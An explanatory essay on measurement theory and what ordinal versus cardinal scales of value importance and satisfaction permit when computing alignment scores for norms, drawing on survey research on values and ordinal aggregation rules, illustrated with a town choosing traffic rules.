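# Ordinal and Cardinal Scales of Value Importance and the Alignment Measures They Permit

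## What a value alignment score is made of, and what a measurement scale is

Value alignment is the problem of making rules, institutions and AI systems serve human values. Some researchers in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies many agents acting in a shared environment, compute a *degree of alignment*. This number, often between -1 and 1, is meant to express how well a norm serves one or more values. A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action. A value is a standard, such as safety or fairness, by which people judge actions or states of the world as better or worse. The conclusions people can draw from the number depend on the measurements behind it. Measurement theory, which developed in twentieth-century psychology and mathematics, provides ways to check whether those conclusions are justified.

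Suppose a town must choose between lowering the speed limit on its main street (rule A) and banning through traffic there during school hours (rule B). A consultant reports an alignment score of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for leaving things as they are. The council might conclude that A is better aligned than B. It might go further and conclude that A is about 17 per cent better, or that A's lead over B is half as large as B's lead over doing nothing. These conclusions require different amounts of information, and the council cannot tell from the scores alone which of them are justified.

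### The parts of a score

To arrive at 0.7, the consultant needed several kinds of input. One is the *importance* of each value, such as how much safety counts compared with fairness. Importance can be a rank or a weight, which is a number that multiplies one value before the values are added up. Another input is *satisfaction*, how far each rule fulfils each value. The consultant also needed the probabilities of the various outcomes, because nobody knows exactly how drivers will respond to a new rule. Particular people make all these judgments, and their scales may differ.

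Importance and satisfaction are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to the same value. A resident can consider safety very important and also think that rule B does nothing for it. The two can also be measured on different scales. A traffic engineer may measure the satisfaction of safety as injuries prevented per year, a quantity with a natural zero, while the only evidence about importance is a survey in which residents ranked safety first, fairness second and quiet third. Or the council may have negotiated exact weights but be able to rate the fairness of each rule only as "poor", "fair" or "good". Multiplying importance by satisfaction does not supply the information that the weaker measurement lacks.

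In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) represent a value as a taxonomy, with a general concept such as fairness at the top and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each property has an importance, and a separate function gives the degree to which someone's behaviour satisfies it. They leave the form of importance open. People may find it more natural to supply an ordering, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values they draw on, asked people to rate values from -1, for a value they opposed, to 7. For their own example, Osman and d'Inverno choose numbers between -1 and 1, which they say are easier to compute with than partial orders. That is a fair reason for a programmer, but it doesn't show whether people's judgments contain the information that the numbers appear to carry.

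Their example concerns a mutual-aid community whose idea of fairness has two parts. The first compares members' requests for help with their offers of it, and has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5. The second, an even spread of tasks over volunteers, has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. Averaging the products of importance and satisfaction gives a score of (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. The first satisfaction figure comes from the ratio R of requests to offers. When R exceeds 1, they rescale it as (R − 1)/(max R − 1), and the designer has to pick the maximum for each application. If R is 3, a maximum of 5 gives the 0.5 in the example. A maximum of 9 would give 0.25 and lower the score to 0.35, although nobody in the community had behaved differently.

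### Numbers that stand for observed relations

The modern classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, debated the question for years without reaching agreement. One member argued that laws about the intensity of sensations are meaningless until someone explains what it would mean to add two sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale developed by the psychologist Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement comes in several forms. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and argued that different rules produce different types of scale. He distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

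Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, gave this a stricter form by splitting it into two problems. The first is representation. One starts with a set of objects and a relation among them that someone can observe, and looks for numbers whose relations have the same structure. For the town, the objects are the options and the relation might be "at least as safe as". The numbers represent it if

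f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x is at least as safe as y.

This works only if the relation is transitive (if x is at least as safe as y, and y as z, then x is at least as safe as z) and connected (for any two options, at least one is at least as safe as the other), as Luce and Suppes set out in *Representational Measurement Theory*. A relation with both properties is a *weak order*, and numbers can represent any weak order on a finite list of options. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the same starting point for AI evaluation, where the objects are AI systems and the relation is "at least as capable as".

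The second problem is uniqueness, which concerns what other assignments of numbers would have worked equally well. If the consultant observed only the order of the three options, then 3, 2 and 1 represent it just as well as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and so do 100, 7 and 2. A change of numbers that keeps all the information the scale carries is an *admissible transformation*, and the set of admissible transformations determines the type of the scale.

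On an ordinal scale, every strictly increasing function is admissible because it preserves order. On an interval scale, only functions of the form x → ax + b are admissible, with a greater than 0. The constant a changes the unit and b moves the zero, as in the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius. On a ratio scale, the zero is fixed, so only x → ax remains, as in the conversion from pounds to kilograms. Scales of the interval type or stronger are *cardinal*, because their numbers represent the size of differences. The strongest type is what Suppes and Zinnes class as an absolute scale, such as a count of the people in a room, where there is no unit to choose.

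| Scale type | Admissible transformation | Familiar example | Statements that survive (each row adds to the rows above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts | x and y belong to the same class |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | x ranks above y |
| Interval | x → ax + b, a > 0 | temperature in °C or °F, calendar dates | the gap between x and y is twice the gap between z and w; one group's mean is higher than another's |
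| Ratio | x → ax, a > 0 | mass, length, periods of time | x is twice y; x is 10 per cent more than y |

### Which statements are meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales it involves. In this technical sense, a false statement can be meaningful. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives the example "I weigh a thousand times what I weighed last year", which is false in both kilograms and pounds. A statement is meaningless if changing the unit, zero or set of labels can change whether it is true.

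Suppes and Zinnes give an example in which yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, so today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Neither scale describes the weather more correctly than the other, so the statement that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's is meaningless on these scales.

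Ratios of temperature *differences*, unlike ratios of temperatures, are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is again 0.95.

Averages of ranks fail in a way that matters more for value scores. Suppose the town tries each rule on three streets and one inspector grades the safety of every street from 1 to 4, where only the order of the grades carries information. Rule A earns 1, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3. Rule B earns 2, 3 and 3, with a mean of about 2.7, so A appears to be ahead. Now relabel the four grades as 1, 5, 6 and 7. The order is intact, so the change is admissible, but A's mean is now 5 and B's about 5.7. The winner depends on the labels. The medians do not have this trouble: A's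 middle street has a better grade than B's under either labelling. (With an even number of streets the usual median, halfway between the two middle grades, would bring the averaging back in.)

Stevens conceded that psychologists constantly average ordinal data and often get fruitful results. Whether a scale type can rule out a statistic at all is still disputed. The inspector's grades are a single example of the risk, but one example is enough to make the comparison of means meaningless in the technical sense.

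Suppes and Zinnes point out that meaningfulness depends on the whole statement in which an operation occurs, so it would be a mistake to reduce these rules to a list of banned operations. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's, because moving the zero by b adds 2b to one side and only b to the other. But it is meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February, even though computing an average involves adding, because moving the zero shifts both averages by b, however many days each month has.

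### Differences on an interval scale form a ratio scale

The temperature example is an instance of a general fact. Let x and y be two readings on an interval scale, and change the scale by an admissible transformation. The difference becomes

(ax + b) − (ay + b) = a(x − y).

Because the constant b cancels, changing the scale only multiplies differences by a. Differences therefore form a ratio scale, and a difference of zero is a true zero because it means the two readings are equal. Stevens gives the example of calendar dates, which form an interval scale, so it makes no sense to call one year twice another. Periods of time are differences between dates and form a ratio scale, so one period can be twice as long as another.

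Suppose now that the town's scores lie on an interval scale. The council can then convert them from a range of -1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving, which turns 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. Rule A was 17 per cent better than B on the old range and is about 6 per cent better on the new one, so the percentage depends on where the zero is placed. A's lead over B is still half of B's lead over the status quo. If the scores are merely ordinal, that comparison is not preserved either, because 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 would represent the same order but make A's lead over B four times B's lead over the status quo. If 0 marks a real neutral point, at which a rule neither serves nor harms the town's values, then moving the zero is not admissible. If only the unit is arbitrary, the scale is a ratio scale and the 17 per cent stands.

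The same reasoning applies to shortfalls from a target. Poverty researchers often divide a household's shortfall by the poverty cutoff, but *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) notes that an interval scale allows the shortfall and not this division, because the division requires a natural zero. Nutrition scores, for example, have no natural zero, so analysts who want a normalised gap for them have to assume a reference floor to serve as one. They then divide one difference by another, and the arbitrary constants cancel. Similarly, a council that wants to announce that a rule takes it 80 per cent of the way to its safety target has to state the starting level from which it measures progress.

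### Several scales in one statement

An alignment score usually combines more than one scale, and each scale involves its own arbitrary choices. Roberts and colleagues therefore count a statement as meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same when someone transforms every scale in it *independently*. This is a much stricter test than transforming a single scale, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

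*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The driver cares about efficiency, measured as negative travel time, and sustainability, measured as negative fuel use. The city route scores -1.8 on efficiency and -2.0 on sustainability; the motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. The driver considers efficiency twice as important, so the weights are 2 and 1. The city route then totals 2 × (-1.8) − 2.0 = -5.6 and the motorway 2 × (-2.1) − 1.2 = -5.4. The motorway has the higher total, although it is worse on efficiency, the value the driver considers more important.

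Recording fuel in a unit twice as large halves every sustainability figure. With the weights still at 2 and 1, the city route totals -4.6 and the motorway -4.8, so the city route now scores higher. Doubling the weight on sustainability would restore the original result. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement, and they tie "twice as important" to the particular measures they have chosen. A weight of this kind both expresses importance and converts hours into litres, so anyone who changes the unit of satisfaction has to change the weight too.

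### How researchers represent value systems

A *value system* is a set of values together with their relative importance to a person or group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of representing one: an ordering of the values, weights on how far each value is satisfied, preferences over alternatives, and other methods such as Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies.

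Choosing among these also means choosing a scale. An ordering makes importance ordinal. Serramia and colleagues, for instance, select the set of norms best aligned with an ordered set of values. Weights express more than an ordering, since a weight of 2 against 1 fixes the rate at which one value makes up for another. When people give preferences over alternatives, they compare whole options, such as one route with another, and need not mention importance, so a researcher has to infer it. A taxonomy can hold either ranks or numbers.

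A model often starts with one kind of information and ends with another. In the 2026 paper with Vamplew, the alignment of a course of action with a single value is initially only a weak order, in which one sequence of states and actions is at least as aligned with safety as another. The researchers then represent each weak order by a numerical function, give each person positive weights that sum to 1, and add the weighted functions. They also assume that a society largely agrees on what satisfies each value and that its members differ mainly in the importance they assign. A weak order alone allows any strictly increasing change to its function, but even a change of unit can reverse which option has the higher sum, as in the example of the two routes. The weighted model therefore also assumes that some linear combination of these functions reproduces the person's preferences over whole courses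 of action, which does not follow from the separate rankings by safety, comfort or speed.

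## Finding out what scale a set of value data is on

Suppose the town's consultant wants to know how much residents care about safety, fairness and quiet. She can ask them to rank the three, rate each one separately, pick the most and least important from short lists, or divide 100 points among them. She can also infer how much they care from the choices they make, without asking about values. All these methods produce similar-looking numbers, but the form of the question usually establishes only an order of importance, and showing that the numbers carry more information than that requires separate evidence.

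### What each way of asking yields

The psychologist Milton Rokeach gave people two lists of eighteen values and asked them to rank each list by personal importance. According to *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011), later researchers came to treat such rankings as the gold standard because theories of values hold that people act on the relative importance of competing values. Ranking a long list is hard work, so the sociologist Melvin Kohn used a shorter procedure for the qualities that parents want in children. From a list of thirteen, parents pick the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This produces a ranking with five levels and many ties.

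Schwartz preferred ratings. In his Value Survey, respondents rate how important each of more than fifty values is as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from -1 to 7. People with little schooling found this difficult, so Schwartz (2003) proposed a simpler format for the European Social Survey. Respondents read a short portrait of a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and tick one of six boxes from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The analyst turns the boxes into numbers from 1 to 6. This procedure doesn't show that the step between the two lowest boxes is the same size as the step between the two highest, so without further evidence the ratings count only as ordinal.

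Lee, Soutar and Louviere used best-worst scaling in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. They showed people eleven sets of values and asked which value in each set was most important to them and which was least. A value's score is the difference between the number of times a person picks it as most important and the number of times they pick it as least important, divided by the number of times it appears. A value that appears six times and is picked as most important four times and least important once scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Lee and colleagues describe the result as an interval scale, and Soutar (2021) suggests that another way of computing the score may give a ratio scale.

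That claim rests on an assumption about how people choose. Someone who never wavered from her ranking would always pick the highest-ranked value in each set. Her scores would depend only on her ranking and the make-up of the sets, whatever the distances between the values. The scores can reflect those distances only if people choose less consistently between values that are nearly equal to them, and a statistical model of choice is needed to infer distance from that inconsistency.

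A points budget may be less informative than it looks. A resident who gives safety 60 points, fairness 30 and quiet 10 may mean only that safety comes first by a clear margin, and have chosen round numbers to show it. The consultant can't conclude from the points alone that she thinks safety matters twice as much as fairness.

Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, used data from a Dutch energy consultation in which 1,376 people divided points among six policies, often adding written reasons. The researchers marked each value as relevant or irrelevant to each policy. For each person, they then added up the points given to the policies relevant to each value, and kept only the order of the values. The totals would have been misleading as weights because cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six policies, so it received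 the full 100 points from everyone and came first, or joint first, however a person had divided the points.

The written reasons helped with this. If someone's reason for a policy named one value but not another that she was estimated to rank higher, the researchers treated the unnamed value as irrelevant to that policy for her and recomputed the ranking. Two people who knew the consultation also judged pairs of values from the same choices and reasons. Where they agreed, a method combining choices and reasons matched their judgment 3.31 times as often as one using choices alone. But they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons both had made, or 45 per cent. If two informed readers disagree this often about which of two values matters more to a person, the same choices and reasons are unlikely to show how much more it matters.

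### Whether people have a ranking to report

A ranking question makes every respondent produce a transitive order, including respondents who do not have one. Jacoby tested whether American adults have such an order for five values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Respondents saw all ten sets of three values and picked the most and least important in each. Every pair of values occurs in three of the sets, so Jacoby could check whether people ranked the pair the same way each time and whether their choices across pairs were transitive.

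Of the 812 people who completed the task, about 70 per cent made choices that formed a full ranking, based on the majority choice for each pair. Nobody chose the same way all three times on all ten pairs. In an earlier survey with similar values, almost 88 per cent of people made choices that formed a full ranking. A few weeks after the task, following the 2006 election, 652 people ranked the five values directly. The typical correlation between a person's ranking and her earlier choices was 0.70, but for about 12 per cent of people it was negative.

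Jacoby concludes, with reservations, that rankings represent most people's values well. The choices of the remaining 30 per cent did not show an order, which could be due to real indifference or careless answers, and he cannot separate the two. A researcher who accepts everyone's ranking therefore imposes an order on these people that their own choices did not show.

### Scores that have to trade off

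Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 for everybody, and when people divide 100 points among values, their scores add up to 100. Psychologists call scores with a constant total *ipsative*. Anyone who knows all but one of a person's scores can work out the last one from the total.

Suppose a resident gives safety 50 points, fairness 30 and quiet 20. Then a nightclub opens next door, and she wants to give quiet 40. If she divides the remaining 60 points between safety and fairness in the same proportion as before, safety gets 37.5 and fairness 22.5. Her score for safety has dropped by a quarter, although she cares about safety as much as before.

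The fixed total also tends to make values correlate negatively across people. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts. A fixed total has zero variance, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. With only two values, the correlation is exactly -1, whatever people believe. A negative correlation between safety and fairness in ranking data is therefore poor evidence that people who care more about one care less about the other.

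Best-worst scores behave in the same way. A person picks one "most" and one "least" from each set, so their scores add up to zero if all values appear equally often. The ten averages that Lee and colleagues report add up to -0.01, which is zero apart from rounding.

Separate ratings have no fixed total. A resident can rate everything as very important, and many people nearly do. Schwartz therefore advises researchers to *centre* the ratings by subtracting each person's mean rating from each of their ratings. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives the same advice for the European Social Survey's values questions and takes the mean over all the items a person answered. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's two reasons. People use the response scale differently, and trade-offs between values are what influence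 behaviour, so researchers should measure a value's importance relative to the person's other values.

If one resident rates safety, fairness and quiet at 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them at 4, 3 and 2, centring turns both sets into 1, 0 and -1. Treating the two residents as identical is right if the second is merely a more cautious rater, but wrong if she cares less about all three values. Centring also does not remove differences in spread. A third resident's ratings of 6, 4 and 2 become 2, 0 and -2, and the consultant cannot tell whether she feels more strongly or just uses more of the scale.

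Centring also relies on an average, so relabelling can change its result, as it did with the inspector's mean safety grades. If a person rates safety 6, fairness 4 and quiet 1, the mean is 3.67 and fairness lies 0.33 above it. Relabelling the top box from 6 to 9 preserves the order but raises the mean to 4.67, which puts fairness 0.67 below it. Whether fairness counts as one of her stronger values therefore depends on the label of the box she ticked for safety.

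Borg and Bardi object to treating a person's mean rating as noise. Someone who gives every value a low rating may be less guided by values in general, which could matter for outcomes such as a sense of direction in life. In five samples of 69 to 2,261 people, they found that the mean rating correlated at 0.978 or more with the first principal component, the dimension that accounts for the most variation in the ratings. Centring therefore removes nearly all of that dimension, which accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variance.

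Centring can also change substantive findings. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which the value of power correlated with the personality trait agreeableness at -0.57 in centred ratings and at -0.25 in raw ones. Centred ratings measure how highly people rate power compared with their other values, while raw ratings measure how highly they rate it in absolute terms. Centred ratings are therefore closer to what a researcher needs for a score that weighs one value against another.

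### Comparing rankings with ratings

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey, to examine whether rankings and ratings agree on the order of values in the population and on differences between individuals. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a paper on the same experiment, gives results for 973 parents, some of whom ranked thirteen qualities using Kohn's procedure while others rated the same qualities on a five-point scale.

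Parents as a whole put the qualities in almost the same order in both formats, with honesty first and a rank correlation of 0.966. But in the rankings, self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) and conformity (obedience, good manners) lay at opposite ends of one dimension. In the ratings they formed two dimensions with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44 per cent of the variance between self-direction and conformity in the rankings and 27 per cent in the ratings.

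The paper takes this as support for rankings. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the model for the rankings fitted the data poorly and the fixed total of the ranks makes the qualities more likely to appear opposed. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, traced much of the disagreement to respondents who rate everything as highly and equally desirable. When they removed these respondents from a sample of 466 adults in the same survey, ratings and rankings gave similar results.

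Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, reached the opposite conclusion about which format is better. Their participants both ranked and rated 42 values, then gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged the ethics of 74 behaviours. Across 36 associations between a value and a related attitude or judgment, ratings predicted better overall. They also tended to predict better among people who made few or moderate distinctions between values. A plausible reason is that people who consider two values equally important can say so in a rating but must invent a difference in a ranking. The uniform answers that Krosnick and Alwin removed may include both lazy responses and honest ties.

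Lee and colleagues compared best-worst choices with Schwartz's ratings by assigning 404 people from an Australian online panel to the first method and 202 to the second. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The best-worst scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted order around the circle, compared with 0.73 for the ratings, and the best-worst questionnaire took 12 minutes less. The researchers also correlated the ten values with 20 everyday behaviours. With raw ratings, 86 significant correlations were between a value and a behaviour associated with a different value. There were 28 such correlations with best-worst scores and 20 with ratings adjusted for each person's mean.

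Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing each person's general level, which best-worst scoring does automatically. In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues later found support for a refined, 19-value version of the theory in three best-worst studies of 784, 439 and 383 people.

These studies help a researcher choose a questionnaire, but they do not show what type of scale its data are on, because ordinal data can also predict attitudes and reproduce the circular arrangement of values.

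### Testing whether differences add up

To show that importance has an interval scale, a researcher needs judgments about differences. The consultant could ask a resident which is larger, the step in importance from quiet to fairness or the step from fairness to safety. She is then looking for a function f such that

f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(c) − f(d) exactly when the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c.

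If such a function exists and there are enough closely spaced items, it is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which makes it an interval scale. The resident's judgments about steps, like her judgments about levels, must be transitive, and adjacent steps must add up to the step that spans them.

Let a be quiet, b fairness and c safety. Suppose the resident judges the step from a to b to be equal to the step from b to c, and call its size u. Then

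f(c) − f(a) = [f(c) − f(b)] + [f(b) − f(a)] = u + u = 2u.

The step from quiet to safety must be twice the size of either smaller step. If she judges it to be three times as large, no numbers can represent her answers, because the same difference would have to equal both 2u and 3u, where u is the size of each smaller step.

People may be bad at judging what "twice" means, so a version of the test without multiples is useful. It adds three more values, greenery, convenience and health. If a resident judges that the step from greenery to convenience equals the step from quiet to fairness, and that the step from convenience to health equals the step from fairness to safety, then the step from greenery to health must equal the step from quiet to safety. She fails the test if she calls one of these last two steps larger than the other.

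A single mismatch between prediction and observation proves little. It can mean that the theory is wrong, that the measurements contain error, or both, as Hand (1996) points out in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. Repeating the questions, as Jacoby did with pairs of values, helps to distinguish measurement error from a wrong theory.

Short lists also make an interval scale hard to establish. If the consultant learns only that the step from fairness to safety is larger than the step from quiet to fairness, then scores of 0, 1 and 3 for quiet, fairness and safety fit the data, and so do 0, 1 and 10. The resident has supplied more than a ranking but much less than an interval scale. Even an interval scale would have an arbitrary zero, so the consultant could compare gaps in importance but could not call safety twice as important as fairness.

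### Conjoint measurement

Few people have ever had to judge the size of a difference in importance. Conjoint measurement, which Luce, the statistician John Tukey and others developed in the 1960s, does not require them to. The researcher varies two or more attributes of the options, and people say only which of two whole options they prefer. Hand explains that, under certain conditions, the ordering given by these preferences is enough to produce interval scales.

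The method uses one attribute to measure the other. Suppose the consultant describes street plans by their levels of safety and fairness, and a resident is indifferent between a plan with safety at level 1 and fairness at level 2 and a plan with safety at level 2 and fairness at level 1. For her, raising fairness from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising safety from 1 to 2. If the same improvement in fairness is also worth as much as raising safety from 2 to 3, the two steps in safety are equal in value to her. By repeating this, the consultant can mark off equal intervals of safety without asking her how large any step is.

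The method requires that the value of a plan be a sum, s(x) + t(y), where s depends only on the plan's safety x and t only on its fairness y. A survey can detect some preferences that violate this requirement. The simplest condition to check is *independence*, which means that a resident who prefers more of one attribute at one level of the other must prefer more of it at every level of the other. For example, someone may want more police patrols if officers treat everyone alike but fewer if they single out her neighbours. No sum of a number for patrols and a number for fair treatment can represent both preferences.

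A further requirement, *double cancellation*, involves three levels of each attribute. Write (1, 2) for a plan with safety at level 1 and fairness at level 2. If a resident likes (1, 2) at least as much as (2, 1), and (2, 3) at least as much as (3, 2), then an additive model gives

s(1) + t(2) ≥ s(2) + t(1)

s(2) + t(3) ≥ s(3) + t(2).

Adding the two lines and cancelling s(2) and t(2) leaves s(1) + t(3) ≥ s(3) + t(1). The resident must therefore like (1, 3) at least as much as (3, 1). If she consistently prefers (3, 1), her preferences cannot be represented as a sum of s and t, even if she passes the test of independence.

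The theory also assumes that the levels are fine enough for a change in one attribute to balance a change in the other. "Poor", "fair" and "good" may be too coarse for that. Cancellation tests still apply to such data, but passing them only loosely determines the spacing of the levels. When all the conditions hold, the scales for safety and fairness share a unit, so the researcher can compare a gain in one with a loss in the other. Separate rankings or ratings of the two values do not allow this comparison.

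An analyst can also use a statistical model to estimate the distances between rating categories. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, recommends the models of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which base these estimates on how often people use each category. The analyst can check how well the model fits, but the distances still depend on the model as well as on the answers.

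### The dispute over permissible statistics

Most value surveys include none of these tests, and researchers average the ratings anyway. In 1951 Stevens drew up a rule against this, which lists the statistics that each type of scale permits. Nominal data allow counts and the mode, ordinal data add medians and percentiles, interval data add means and standard deviations, and ratio data add geometric means. Textbooks turned the rule into charts for choosing a statistical test, and some software blocked analyses that the declared scale did not permit.

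Frederic Lord, a psychometrician, mocked the rule in a 1953 story, which *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells. A professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of giving the freshmen unusually low ones. He objects that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician adds, squares and averages them to test the accusation, arguing that the arithmetic works the same wherever the numbers came from.

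Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question being asked as much as on the data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, which treats the number as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. They also use Tukey's argument that many measurements are nearly interval but slightly miscalibrated, and that reducing them to ranks discards good information. They still recommend checking, after the analysis, whether the data can plausibly support the kind of scale that the conclusion requires.

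Tukey's argument is the strongest of these for averaging value ratings, since the six boxes may well be roughly evenly spaced. But someone with a miscalibrated postal balance can measure its error with a better balance. Without tests like those above, researchers have no better measure of importance to check the boxes against.

Hand traces the confusion to the difference between calculating a statistic and interpreting it. A significance test makes assumptions about how numbers are distributed, and it can be valid wherever the numbers come from. But a conclusion about the quantity they represent may not follow. Lord's professor faced a question about the shirt numbers themselves, which didn't measure any underlying quantity, so the test settled it. If the consultant finds that the north of the town has a significantly higher mean rating for safety than the south, her result is sound as a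 statement about the ratings. It doesn't establish that northerners attach more importance to safety on average, because spacing the numbers assigned to the boxes differently could reverse the result.

Hand notes that a comparison of means can hold under every order-preserving relabelling of a particular data set, and that one group then *stochastically dominates* the other. The consultant can check for this one box at a time. If the share of northerners who ticked that box or a higher one is never below the southern share, and is above it at least once, the northern mean is higher under every relabelling. The inspector's safety grades for rules A and B fail this check because A received both the worst grade and the best ones.

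Hand traces the dispute to different theories of what measurement is. On the representational theory, which Suppes and Zinnes set out, a preference score records only observed relations, usually an order. On what Hand calls the classical theory, there is a real quantity of preference and the score is an imperfect reading of it. On the operational theory, preference *is* the number that the procedure produces, so averaging it is legitimate and other researchers can replicate the result. An operational reading suits a survey that tracks the same questionnaire from year to year, but it is much less suitable when a council uses the numbers to decide how much fairness to give up for safety, because the council wants to know about the residents' concerns, not their questionnaire answers.

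Marchant argues in *Meaningless but useful information* that a statement that fails the technical test of meaningfulness can still be useful if it comes with enough detail to make its truth the same for every observer, such as the exact scale that produced it. "The average agreement in this room is 3.2" meets this condition if the speaker also shows the five-point scale. By that standard, the consultant may publish a mean safety rating of 4.4 if she prints the six boxes and their numbers beside it.

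## Comparing options when the values are only ranked

Suppose the consultant has established only that residents rank safety first, fairness second and quiet third. She has no weights to multiply by, but she can still compare plans using several rules that rely only on order. Some need the order of the plans on each value, some also need the order of the values, and others need grades that can be ranked across values.

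Suppose, too, that engineers and residents have graded three plans as poor, fair, good or excellent on each value.

| Plan | Safety | Fairness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | good | fair | fair |
| School-hours traffic ban | excellent | poor | good |
| No change | fair | fair | poor |

### Rules that need no weights

*Dominance* requires the fewest assumptions. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The lower speed limit dominates no change, because it is safer, quieter and equally fair. The consultant can conclude this without knowing which value matters most, or whether "good" safety is equivalent to "good" quiet. She could relabel the grades for each value separately and get the same result. But dominance cannot settle many choices. The traffic ban is the safest and quietest plan but also the least fair, so dominance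 cannot rank it against either of the others.

*Lexicographic* comparison also uses the ranking of the values. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The consultant compares plans on safety, turns to fairness only if they tie on safety, and turns to quiet only if they tie on both. This puts the ban first, the speed limit second and no change third. Each value can still have its own ordinal scale, because she compares plans on one value at a time. The method requires very little measurement, but it makes the strong assumption that, for the residents, no gain in fairness could make up for any loss of safety. Residents can rank safety first in a survey without believing this.

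A third group of rules compares grades across values. These rules don't require the values to be ranked, but they do require a common ordinal scale, on which "good" safety counts the same as "good" fairness. If the consultant judges each plan by its worst grade, the speed limit wins, because its worst grade is "fair" and the other two plans each have a "poor". If she judges by the best grade, the ban wins. The ban also wins by median grade, which is "good" for the ban and "fair" for the other two.

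These rules ignore most of the grades, so they often produce ties. Under the median, the speed limit ties with no change, although the speed limit dominates it. Under the minimum, the ban ties with no change. The consultant can break a tie between minimums by comparing the second-worst grades and then the third-worst, a rule called *leximin*. The ban then beats no change, because the ban's second-worst grade is good and the second-worst grade for no change is only fair.

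### What a shared ordinal scale allows

Relabelling ordinal grades can change which option has the higher mean, as it did with the inspector's safety grades, but not which has the higher minimum or maximum, because the grades stay in the same order. Marichal (2002), in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*, therefore rules out the mean for such grades but permits using the grade at any fixed position in their sorted order.

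Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, describe all the functions that turn several grades on one ordinal scale into a single score, such that applying the same increasing relabelling to every grade never changes which of two options scores higher. If such a function is continuous and *idempotent*, meaning that an option with the same grade on every value gets that grade as its score, it must consist entirely of minima and maxima. If the scale has no fixed top or bottom, continuity can be replaced by the requirement that raising a grade never lowers the score. If idempotency is not required, a continuous function must be either constant or a strictly increasing or decreasing function of such a minimum-maximum rule.

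With two values there are four of these rules: the grade on one value, the grade on the other, the lower of the two and the higher of the two. With three values there are eighteen. One of them takes the higher of a plan's fairness and quiet grades, then keeps the lower of that grade and the safety grade. This gives safety a special role without a weight, since good grades elsewhere cannot raise the plan's overall grade above its safety grade. A rule that treats all values alike must pick a fixed position in the sorted grades, such as the lowest or the second lowest. If the number of values is odd, the median is the only one of these that also gives a consistent result when the scale is reversed.

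The most common grade, or mode, shows why the theorem needs continuity or the condition on raising grades. The mode doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the grades either. But suppose a plan has the grades poor, good and good, so its mode is good. If it improves from good to excellent on one value, all three grades are different. Marichal and Mesiar settle such ties by taking the lowest grade, so the improvement lowers the plan's score from good to poor.

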